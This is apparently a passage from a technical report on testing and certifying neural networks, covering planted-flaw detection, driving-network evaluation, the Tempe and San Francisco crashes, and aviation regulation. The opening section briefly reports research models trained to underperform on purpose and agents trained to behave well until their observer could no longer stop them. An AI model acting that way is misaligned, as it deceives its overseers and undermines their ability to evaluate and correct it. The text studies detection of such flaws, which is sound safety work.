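Some features of these experiments make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. All the language models in AuditBench and TrojAI got their flaws through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, whereas a flaw that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when they had fine-tuned the networks from one known original, because a detector could examine what had changed. The developers of a new runway detector would have no sound original to compare it with. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a single training example might not restore performance so easily in a model whose underperformance was not planted.

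Other features make planted flaws harder to find. The people who planted them usually tried to hide them too, which no one does with accidental flaws. The models in the underperformance games had learned when to do badly without having to reason about it. A model that had to work out when to do so might leave traces in its written reasoning, and its activations might represent the deception more clearly, which would help a probe detect it.

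It is also uncertain whether a planted flaw would arise on its own. The TrojAI evaluators set up simple simulated worlds in which an agent would gain by behaving well until its observer could no longer stop it. No agent learned to do this by itself, though the evaluators could easily train the behaviour in. Testing a detector on such agents therefore tests it on a flaw that ordinary training did not produce, at least in those simple worlds.

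For image networks, there is direct evidence that the two kinds of flaw overlap. Clean networks in TrojAI sometimes set off the detectors because they had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. The programme counted these alarms as errors because nobody had tampered with the networks, but a safety assessor would count some of them as real findings. If a search for triggers found that a certain pattern of shadow makes the runway detector miss the runway, the weakness would matter whether or not somebody had planted it. This is a good reason to run such searches even when the developer is trustworthy.

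### How much a failed search is worth

Seth and Sankarapu, like Srivastava, argue that output tests cannot rule out a flaw that stays hidden during testing. They want developers to give evaluators probes, patching experiments and comparisons of a model before and after training. Their argument about output tests is sound, but a white-box search that finds nothing has a similar weakness, because the flaw may lie in activations that no one examined. Seth and Sankarapu accept that white-box methods are not yet mature enough to make up for what output tests miss, and Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for those failures.

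Planted flaws can at least put a number on a failed search. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and uses a method that finds such flaws 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench. If the search finds nothing, the probability drops to

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

At the 22.2% average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, it drops only to 8%. Both figures assume that the method never raises a false alarm. False alarms would make clean results rarer but no more informative. Repeating the search helps less than it seems, because a tool that misses a flaw once will often miss it again for the same reason.

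A developer could improve on this by planting flaws in copies of the network under assessment. By the 3/p rule, a search that finds about 60 planted flaws in a row misses no more than 5% of flaws of that kind, with 95% confidence. A clean result on the real network would then reduce a 10% probability of such a flaw to about 0.6%. For the runway detector, the developers could plant flaws that training could plausibly produce, such as sensitivity to shadows, faded paint or wet tarmac. These figures would not apply to kinds of flaw that the developers had not planted.

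## Component tests compared with system tests and accidents

A flaw in a network endangers people only if the rest of the system fails to prevent its effects, and a network with an excellent test score can still be part of an unsafe system. Researchers have studied how well a component's score predicts the safety of the whole system mostly in networks that steer cars, because they can test the same network both alone and while it steers a car.

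### Two ways to test a steering network

An offline test uses recordings from a car driven by a person. Each camera image comes with the steering angle the driver chose. The tester gives the images to the network and measures how far its angles are from the driver's. The network's answers don't affect which image comes next.

In a closed-loop test, the network steers the car in a simulator or on a real road. Each steering command changes the car's position and therefore the next image. The tester measures what the car does, such as whether it stays in its lane.

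Suppose a car travels along a straight road at 10 metres a second, and a network sets its direction for the next metre ten times a second. The table shows three possible networks over ten seconds, during which each gives 100 answers.

| Errors | Average error | Average squared error | Furthest drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° to the left every time | 1° | 1 | 1.75 m |
| 1°, alternately left and right | 1° | 1 | 0.02 m |
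| 20° to the left once, otherwise none | 0.2° | 4 | 0.34 m |

The network with the steady error drives out of its lane. The network with the alternating error has the same scores but stays in the middle of the lane. The single large error gives the worst squared error, a standard measure of such networks, but moves the car only a fifth as far as the steady error does.

These figures assume that the network never reacts to being off-centre. Suppose the network with the steady error also steers back by 1° for every 10 centimetres the car has drifted. The car then settles 10 centimetres to the left of centre, where the correction cancels the error. An offline test can't show whether a network corrects for drift if the recordings come from a good driver, who is seldom off-centre.

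### Steering error and driving quality

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks and tested each at several stages of its training. In the CARLA driving simulator, each network attempted 25 trips through a town and in weather missing from its training data. The researchers then compared each network's offline error with the share of trips it completed.

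Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between squared steering error and success was only 0.39. (All correlations here are absolute values.) Two networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. Leaving out the worse half probably lowers the correlation, because the remaining networks differ less. But a developer would also be choosing among the better networks.

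Better recordings raised the correlation more than better formulas did. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments when the researchers had deliberately disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 when they added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble the view from a car that has gone off course, so they test whether the network would steer back.

With only the forward camera, average absolute error reached 0.61. A cruder measure, based only on whether the network steers left, right or straight on when it should, reached 0.65. Codevilla and colleagues also designed a measure that adds up errors over successive moments to catch steady drift, but it predicted driving no better than simpler measures.

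Brief errors can be as dangerous as steady ones. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar offline errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. In the recordings, the network that crashed made a large, brief error during a turn. Such an error would have done little harm on the straight road in the example.

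*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 versions of a more modern driving network on 36 longer routes. Its driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The left-right-straight measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score. Another measure from the earlier study had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.64 in that study. The paper also mentions another team's finding that a simple model without vision could compete in a ranking based on offline scores.

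Their own measure gives more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same image, with different neurons switched off at random each time, and measure how much its outputs vary. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69, 0.08 higher than that of the best older measure.

The improvement seems to come mainly from giving more weight to difficult images rather than from white-box analysis, although switching neurons off does require access to the inside of the network. When the researchers used the uncertainty of one fixed network to weight the images for all the others, the correlation was 0.67 with one choice of network and 0.73 with another. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty by comparing several separate networks, which requires only their outputs.

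The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The 82 versions included networks that the researchers had weakened by switching off 10% to 30% of their neurons, and developers would not normally have to choose between those. The measure has adjustable weights, so some of its advantage may come from tuning. On a radio-controlled car driving longer outdoor routes, ordinary error predicted the driving score better than the new measure.

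### Different verdicts on the same scenario

A correlation describes how well a score ranks many networks, but an assessor usually has to pass or fail one. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and closed-loop verdicts for three publicly available steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5°, and in the closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two limits roughly correspond, because a car travelling 2.5° off course at 30 kilometres an hour drifts about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

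The table adds up the results for all three networks.

| | Passed in the closed loop | Failed in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Passed offline | 44 | 150 |
| Failed offline | 2 | 74 |

The offline and closed-loop verdicts differed in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In nearly all of these cases, the network passed offline but then strayed too far in the closed loop. In one scenario, a network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Runs that passed offline were only slightly less likely to fail in the closed loop (77%) than runs overall (83%).

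That high failure rate also limits the study's conclusions. The real test recordings for these networks contain only sunny weather, while the simulated scenarios include rain, snow and fog. Offline tests might be more informative for networks used in the conditions they were built for.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which an offline test could safely replace a simulation. None of the rules they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

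Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, disputed these conclusions after replicating the original version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which used 50 scenarios. Their objections included that averaging the error over a whole run hides a few seconds of large error before a failure, and that the correct angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network and so saw different images.

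Stocco and colleagues trained two types of network to drive a small radio-controlled car, and a simulated copy of it, around an 11-metre track. They made the cars fail by corrupting the camera images, for instance with artificial fog. They measured steering error only over the last three seconds before the car left the track, using the steering angle from the most similar training image as the correct angle for each image. Measured this way, the offline and closed-loop results agreed in 94% and 100% of cases in simulation and in 83% and 86% on the physical car.

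This agreement doesn't mean offline testing can predict failures, because nobody can pick out the last three seconds before a failure until a closed-loop test has produced one. The result does show that the network's errors usually become large before the car leaves the track, which helps explain a failure afterwards. When Stocco and colleagues averaged the error over whole runs, as the original study had done, the offline test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other, according to their table of results, though their text gives different rates. Corrupted images may also produce larger and more sudden errors than ordinary driving, which would make the failures easier to spot offline.

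The opposite problem also occurred with the physical car, where the two networks failed the offline test on 4 and 5 of the 18 stretches that the car drove safely. The researchers examined some of these cases and found that the network had merely driven differently from the person who made the recordings. In one, it began to steer left a few frames earlier. An offline test counts any difference from the recorded answer as an error, although several answers may be safe.

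### Weighting an error by its effect on the plan

In a car with separate modules, an object detector passes a list of objects to a planner. An ordinary detection score may give the same penalty for missing a pedestrian at the kerb ahead as for missing one behind a fence. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) instead scores each error by its effect on the planner. The metric is calculated by running the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then comparing the two plans.

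If p is the probability of each possible manoeuvre given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones, the difference between the plans is

Σ p · ln(p / q)

Suppose the planner would brake for a cyclist ahead with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1. If the detector misses the cyclist, these probabilities swap, and the error scores 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Missing a parked car in a side street scores 0 if the plan stays the same. People without special training agreed with this measure significantly more often than with existing detection scores.

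*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) applies the same idea to each road user separately. It gives more weight to errors about the road users that the car's plan is most sensitive to.

However, the size of a change in plan doesn't always reflect how dangerous it is. If a detector reports an object that isn't there, the car might harmlessly pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right. If the detector slightly misplaces a cyclist, the error might barely change the plan and still lead to a collision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) makes a similar criticism of the 2020 measure, arguing that it leaves out context and often misjudges how serious an error is. The paper therefore focuses on planners that explicitly score their options, because these scores can be used to measure how much worse an error makes the outcome.

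*EMPERROR* (2024) first searches for errors that a given detector could plausibly make and that would make the planned path break a safety rule. Testers can then check whether the real detector makes those errors.

All these methods work on recorded scenes, so they are still easy to run. But changing the planner may change the detector's score even if the detector stays the same. The methods also evaluate one plan at a time, so they can miss errors that build up as the car moves.

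### The Uber crash in Tempe

Test designers can include only the situations they think of, whereas accident investigators start with a failure that happened. Investigators can't establish how common the failure is, but they can follow an error through the whole system.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

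| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and travelling along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
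| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash. A test that scored only object detection would have counted this as a success. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never identified that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

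Once the software recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Since it was too late for that, the software planned to slow down gradually.

The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named the probable cause as her failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

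By the time the one-second delay began, the changing labels had already left the software too little time to stop the car. Uber's limits also let braking increase only gradually, taking 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 miles an hour to about 35. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same calculation gives about 23.

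Simulations by the two companies support this. Uber found that its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of her movement and found that the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and both companies already knew which situation their software had to handle.

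A component test could have revealed the changing labels if the testers had used recordings of people pushing bicycles and scored whole sequences instead of single images. It couldn't have shown that each change made the software disregard the woman's earlier movement, because that happened in the prediction stage. Analysis of the classifier's internals might have explained why the label kept changing. But the rules about past positions, crosswalks and delayed braking were deliberate choices, and an engineer could have found them by reading the design, without studying activations.

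A system test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a track would probably have exposed the failure even if the testers knew none of these rules. Uber could have run such a test, since it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators. The situation was also familiar to the operators, who told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

Ordinary road trials, which are also system tests, hadn't prevented the crash. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if no such failure had occurred on those trips, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 6 in 100,000 trips, by the 3/p rule. Some failures would also not have shown up as crashes because operators took over in time.

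### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after that kind of collision, so it moved off and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled the collision-detection software the following month.

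Pulling over is normally a safety measure because it gets a damaged car out of traffic. The accident shows that such a measure can be dangerous if the software that triggers it misreads the situation.

A test of the collision detector alone might have revealed the misjudgement, but only with data from a person lying under or in front of the car. Even then, an ordinary accuracy score would have counted it as one confusion between two types of impact. Analysts examining the whole design could have found the danger without such data by asking what would happen if the car pulled over after misjudging a collision. A system test would have required a dummy on the ground, and testers would have had to keep the test running after the car had stopped to see the second stage of the accident.

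### What component tests do better

Closed-loop tests are slow. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours to simulate just over 700 scenarios, or about half an hour each. At that rate, the 30,000 failure-free runs needed for the runway detector's Level C target would take 15,000 hours, which is about 20 months on one computer or six days on 100. Level B would need 30 million runs, which would take 100 computers about 17 years. Offline testers, by contrast, can reuse the same recordings for every new version of a network, and Codevilla and colleagues' three cameras produce 108,000 images per hour of driving.

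Recordings can also be more realistic than simulations. Ul Haq and colleagues matched real driving sequences with similar simulated ones and compared three networks' average errors on the two. For two of the networks, the errors differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of pairs. For the other network, they differed by more than that in about a third of pairs, always because it did worse on the simulated images. Some of its simulated failures might therefore not happen on a real road. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which only 60% of results carried over between virtual and physical tests.

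Component tests are better for finding where a network is weak. On 1,816 real dashboard videos, Codevilla and colleagues compared three networks that chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. Their overall accuracy ranged only from 78% to 83%. On straight stretches all three scored about 90%, but in turns the worst scored 32% and the best 51%. A developer can respond by collecting more footage of turns. If a closed-loop test shows only that the car left the road, the developer still has to find out which module was responsible. The three-second windows used by Stocco and colleagues can help with this, as can a second-by-second record like the one from Tempe.

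Component results can also carry over to other systems. If two manufacturers use the same pedestrian detector with similar cameras in similar conditions, both can use its test results. They can't share a driving score, because their planners and brakes differ. Planner-centred measures carry over less well but are more closely linked to safety.

Offline tests are useful for choosing between versions of a network if developers use a suitable measure. Codevilla and colleagues checked 12 development choices, such as how much training data to use or how deep to make the network. Selecting by squared error gave the best driver in 6 of them. Selecting by how often the steering error was large relative to the correct angle gave the best driver in 10.

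The developers of the runway detector could use their recorded images in the same way, to choose between versions of the network. They could then test the chosen version in simulated landings, where each estimate changes the aircraft's course and the next image. If a landing failed, they could replay its images through the detector alone to check whether it had located the runway corners incorrectly, or whether the tracker, monitor or flight controls had mishandled correct corner estimates.

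## What certification projects have asked for and accepted

A regulator must accept the evidence for the runway detector before an airline can use it. Regulators have had few chances to do this for neural networks in aircraft, and much of what they expect is still in draft. But the FAA has agreed with one manufacturer on how to show that a small network meets existing safety rules.

### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

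Collins Aerospace developed the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company and the FAA wanted a low-risk trial. The function is at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

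Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design and operational domain, the source and selection of its training data, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings. The paper also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of the function. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which sets out how this evidence can satisfy the existing rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document it uses to settle questions the rules don't cover. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment.

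The FAA required Collins to meet the same safety benchmarks as for an equivalent conventional system, even though the neural network was only a subcomponent.

Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the project's function offered pilots nothing new because "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year. Ford concluded that Collins had "proved it could be done", and Bezzecchi and colleagues also treat the project as proof that such networks can be certified under existing processes.

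That goes slightly further than the facts they report. An approved issue paper settles what the applicant has to show, but it doesn't approve any equipment. Neither account mentions an approved product containing the network, or an aircraft carrying it.

At Level D, Collins also did not have to answer the hardest questions. Cofer, another Collins engineer, argued in 2023 that the tracing rules are irrelevant to neural networks, and asked how a developer could show that training had introduced no unintended behaviour. For an advisory system that the pilot can ignore, good test results may be enough. The runway detector is at Level C, where DO-178C also requires statement coverage, but a single input would meet that requirement without showing anything useful. The Collins agreement therefore sets a precedent for the procedure more than for the evidence a riskier network would need.

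### Two regulators

The FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it settles on general standards, while EASA started with general guidance. The table compares their positions, mostly as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them.

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Route for early applicants | Special conditions and certification review items | Issue papers |
| Main evidence | A controlled learning process, and a network that performs well on new and disturbed inputs | Measurements showing that the deployed system meets its requirements |
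| Data | Documented selection, labelling and quality, suited to the operational domain | Examples covering the whole range of valid inputs |
| Inside the network | Explanations for developers and certifiers, as far as these are achievable | Nothing specific among its six characteristics |
| Where to start | Level C or below, with supervised training completed before use | Fixed networks in low-risk functions, such as advisers at Level D |

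EASA's central idea is learning assurance. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the network meets its requirements. The network must also generalise, meaning it works on inputs that were not in its training data. In its guidance, EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network might do on these new inputs.

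The FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained network, and expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. For the runway detector, precision would be how closely the estimated corners match the labelled ones, and expected error would be how far off they are likely to be in use. The level of confidence is a statistical assessment of how good an estimate is. Behaviour includes what the detector does outside its operational domain, for example at night if the developers trained it for daylight. Data completeness means the examples cover all valid inputs.

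The remaining characteristic, sensitivity, is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the small network from the first section, a small change in x1 around (0.5, 0.1) changes y by the same amount, and around (0.9, 0.5) it changes y by twice as much. A tester can measure both. The formulas also show that y never changes by more than twice the change in x1, which tests at separate points could not establish. An applicant can therefore measure sensitivity by testing, but one who uses the weights can sometimes give a stronger answer.

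The FAA is concerned that the draft international standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the network they deploy. The concern is reasonable, because a developer can follow every step of a good process and still end up with a poor network. The network in the aircraft may also differ from the trained one, because developers train it on powerful computers and then have to convert it for the aircraft's hardware. EASA also acknowledges this problem and asks developers to show that the conversion does not degrade the network.

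Records of the process can still reveal things that measurements miss. A reviewer might find from a log of image sources that nobody photographed a runway in snow, while the error rate on those same images would look fine. The FAA's requirement for complete data partly addresses such gaps, so the two regulators may be closer in practice than the argument about process suggests.

### How much of this concerns the internals

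Neither regulator asks developers to trace neurons to requirements. EASA comes closer to asking for white-box analysis, because it wants developers and certifiers to be able to understand the network's behaviour well enough to justify it and find the causes of errors. It calls this development explainability. Pilots and controllers need a different kind of explanation to help them decide whether to rely on an output.

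Bezzecchi and colleagues mention several ways to explain a network: choosing a design that is easier to interpret, making heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced the output, or extracting rules from the network. Where full insight isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. An applicant could therefore explain little and compensate with a monitor or a backup. EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

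This is a sensible compromise because most explanations are weak, but it leaves much to negotiation. A heatmap may highlight the runway edges even if they have no effect on the network's output. The heatmap adds little to the safety case unless the regulator also asks for an experiment that changes the edges.

Ford's position resembles the argument for never looking inside the network. According to Evans, Ford said that Collins checks what a feature does and how it affects the safety of the system, whatever technique the engineers used to build it. Ford also stressed that a network fixed before installation always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable, but it doesn't mean that the network will treat two similar images alike, or treat either correctly.

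Durand, who had argued with two colleagues for approval based on measured performance alone, was on the same panel, by then working at Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer. He said that developers must prove that their training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet, and that hardware and software around the network must detect its faults. So even a leading advocate of black-box approval wants evidence that can't come from the network's outputs. He also hopes that developers will be able to update trained networks without full recertification, though he said that regulators and industry still have to define how.

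EASA's initial limit at Level C falls roughly where counting failures stops being practical. A small airline could record enough failure-free approaches to show that the runway detector meets the Level C target, but not the Level B target. EASA justifies the limit by the lack of operational experience and accepted methods, not by this calculation. Above Level C, an applicant would need strong evidence of another kind, and no regulator has yet said what evidence would be sufficient.

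### The draft aviation standard

An international committee of companies, authorities and universities has been working since 2019 on a standard that both regulators could accept, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft, ED-324/ARP6983, to the FAA in August 2025.

The draft follows a W-shaped process. Conventional aircraft development is often drawn as a V. Engineers work down from the system's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code, the component and the system. The W adds a V for learning:

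1. Engineers derive requirements for the component from those of the system.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They design and train the model, then verify it on data kept back from training.
4. They convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, using existing standards such as DO-178C.
5. They check that the converted model still performs as the trained one did, and then test the whole system.

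According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, whether the installed model is faithful to the trained one can be judged only after integration. The fifth step therefore cannot be left to the people who check individual pieces of software and hardware.

The ML constituent, meaning the network and its data processing, is where the learning process joins the rest of the aircraft's development. It can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single piece.

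The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model is trained on examples with known answers, and the model must not keep learning in service. It excludes security and human factors. It may not be used for components above Level C, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

Whether a network falls within the limit depends on the system around it. Durand and colleagues rated a missed runway as a Level C failure but a wrong latitude as Level B. If a badly placed runway corner could by itself give the aircraft a wrong latitude, the detector would need a Level B assurance process, and the draft would not apply. The developers would have to argue from the design of the whole landing system that the health monitor and the other sources of guidance prevent this, because examining the network alone could not show it.

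SAE International and EUROCAE write in a draft that safety in machine learning "is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Taken alone, that is wrong, since Uber's software detected the woman in Tempe well before the car hit her, but kept changing its label for her. The claim is more defensible in context, because the draft takes its thresholds from system-level requirements. Safety then depends on whether those requirements cover the right errors, including changing labels.

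The standard is late. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's committee web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

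### Europe's unfinished rules

EASA could not wait for the standard, because the EU's AI Act requires aviation to adopt matching rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant first for the areas of aviation that the Act names and later for others. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers AI built with supervised or unsupervised learning that assists people or works in a team with them.

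The draft standard does not cover unsupervised learning, in which a model learns patterns from data without being given the answers. If EASA adopts the proposal and the standard is published as planned, a developer using unsupervised learning would have specifications to meet but no industry standard on how to meet them.

Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the proposal closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them by September 2026. The proposal sets general standards, which a second proposal is supposed to write into the regulations for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but Ryan still described it as a future step.

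Meanwhile, applicants work from EASA's non-binding concept papers. The second, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team. EASA says individual certification projects may use this guidance until formal rules exist. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit symbols and rules, and advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

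Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In its September 2026 paper, EASA listed guidance, the proposal and research projects among its recent work, but no approved system. The omission is only weak evidence that no system has been approved, because the paper was meant to introduce EASA's approach rather than list approved systems.

### Trials on real networks

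The W-shaped process came out of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software. The first, in 2019 and 2020, used a network that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which used a network that spots other aircraft.

The first project dealt mainly with data, training and generalisation. The second dealt with using the network in an aircraft. It examined how to keep performance guarantees when the model moves to new hardware, how to detect images unlike the training data, and how to combine the network with software that tracks objects between frames. These are mostly questions about the component and the system. The project also surveyed methods for explaining a network and considered which gaps in learning assurance, if any,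 they could fill.

Cima and colleagues warn that if developers use test-set scores to choose between several networks, the winner's score is no longer a fair estimate of its performance. This warning applies to every regulator's scheme. Suppose a developer tests 100 networks, each with a true error rate of 1%, on the same 1,000 images. A typical network will make about 10 errors. If the networks' errors are independent, the luckiest will probably make only about 3, and the developer will report an error rate of 0.3%. An assessor could not discover this by examining the winning network and would have to see the development record, which is a good argument for EASA's interest in process.

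The FAA has also worked with Daedalean on camera-based landing guidance for small aircraft, as a backup to satellite navigation. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that one aim was to assess the W-shaped process, and that in flight tests the system identified both runways it had been trained on and new ones. Success on new runways is direct evidence of generalisation, but a research project is not an approval. Cima and colleagues likewise state that their report creates no expectations about future certification, and one of the two parties that wrote it had a product to sell.

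The EU then funded a study for EASA on whether developers could produce the evidence the agency was asking for. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) tried methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes in pictures of aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

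The consortium found completeness of data hard to measure, which is a serious gap because both regulators ask for it. It identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no tool or method it tried could isolate even some of them. Most had been designed for other purposes, and their results needed expert interpretation. Methods for tables of numbers and for images gave some useful information, but those for speech did not. The consortium recommends using the operational domain to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is missing.

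Generalisation was difficult too. A separate test set can be used to bound the error on new inputs. If the 3,488 images held out for the runway detector were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true miss rate at most 2.1 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. If the detector missed none, the 3/p rule would give a tighter bound of 0.09%. The detector's target is 0.01% per approach, and the images may not be independent because they come from only nine flights.

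Another way is to calculate a limit from the network itself, for example from the size of its weights. This is the most direct use of the internals in the regulators' lists, but it is unreliable. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on weight size are negatively correlated with generalisation, so networks that score better on them tend to do worse on new data.

The small network shows one way such a measure can mislead. Its six weights, counting the two that connect h1 and h2 to y, are all 1 or −1, so their squares add up to 6. Multiplying the incoming weights and biases of both neurons by 10, and dividing the two output weights by 10, leaves the output unchanged for every input but raises the sum to just over 400. More careful measures allow for this kind of rescaling, but an assessor would still want proof that a measure predicts performance on networks like the one under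 review.

The study's performance targets also show why a component's score has to be judged in the context of the whole system. The transcription software's target was a word error rate of 10%. If errors fell on words at random, about two thirds of ten-word instructions would contain at least one. The rate also gives equal weight to an error in a courtesy, which would do no harm, and an error in an altitude, which might.

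### Road vehicles and the SMIRK safety case

The car industry divides safety assurance among several documents. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI elements inside a vehicle. It extends ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle, including its sensors, software, maintenance and surroundings, but sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance.

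AMLAS, a method from the University of York, connects the system and network levels. Its users identify which of the system's safety requirements the network has to help meet and turn these into requirements for the network. They then gather evidence about the data, the training, the tests and the installed model. At each stage, they write an argument for the safety case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee behind the draft aviation standard considered both AMLAS and UL 4600.

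Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case in 2023 for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Radar detects an object in the car's path, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. A second network rejects detections that differ too much from the training data. The table shows the argument from the hazard down to the network.

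| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazards | The car hits a pedestrian, or brakes hard for no reason and another car runs into it |
| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Missed pedestrians | The network misses at most 7% within 50 metres |
| False detections | At most 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| Sequences | In 99% of runs of five images, the network misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once |

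A safety assessor can check whether these numbers are consistent. At 10 images a second, a false detection in 0.1% of images would mean one every 100 seconds. That would be intolerable if each one made the car brake, but it may be acceptable in SMIRK because the network's answer matters only when the radar has already found something in the way. How often that happens depends on the roads and the radar, so studying the network alone can't establish whether 0.1% is acceptable.

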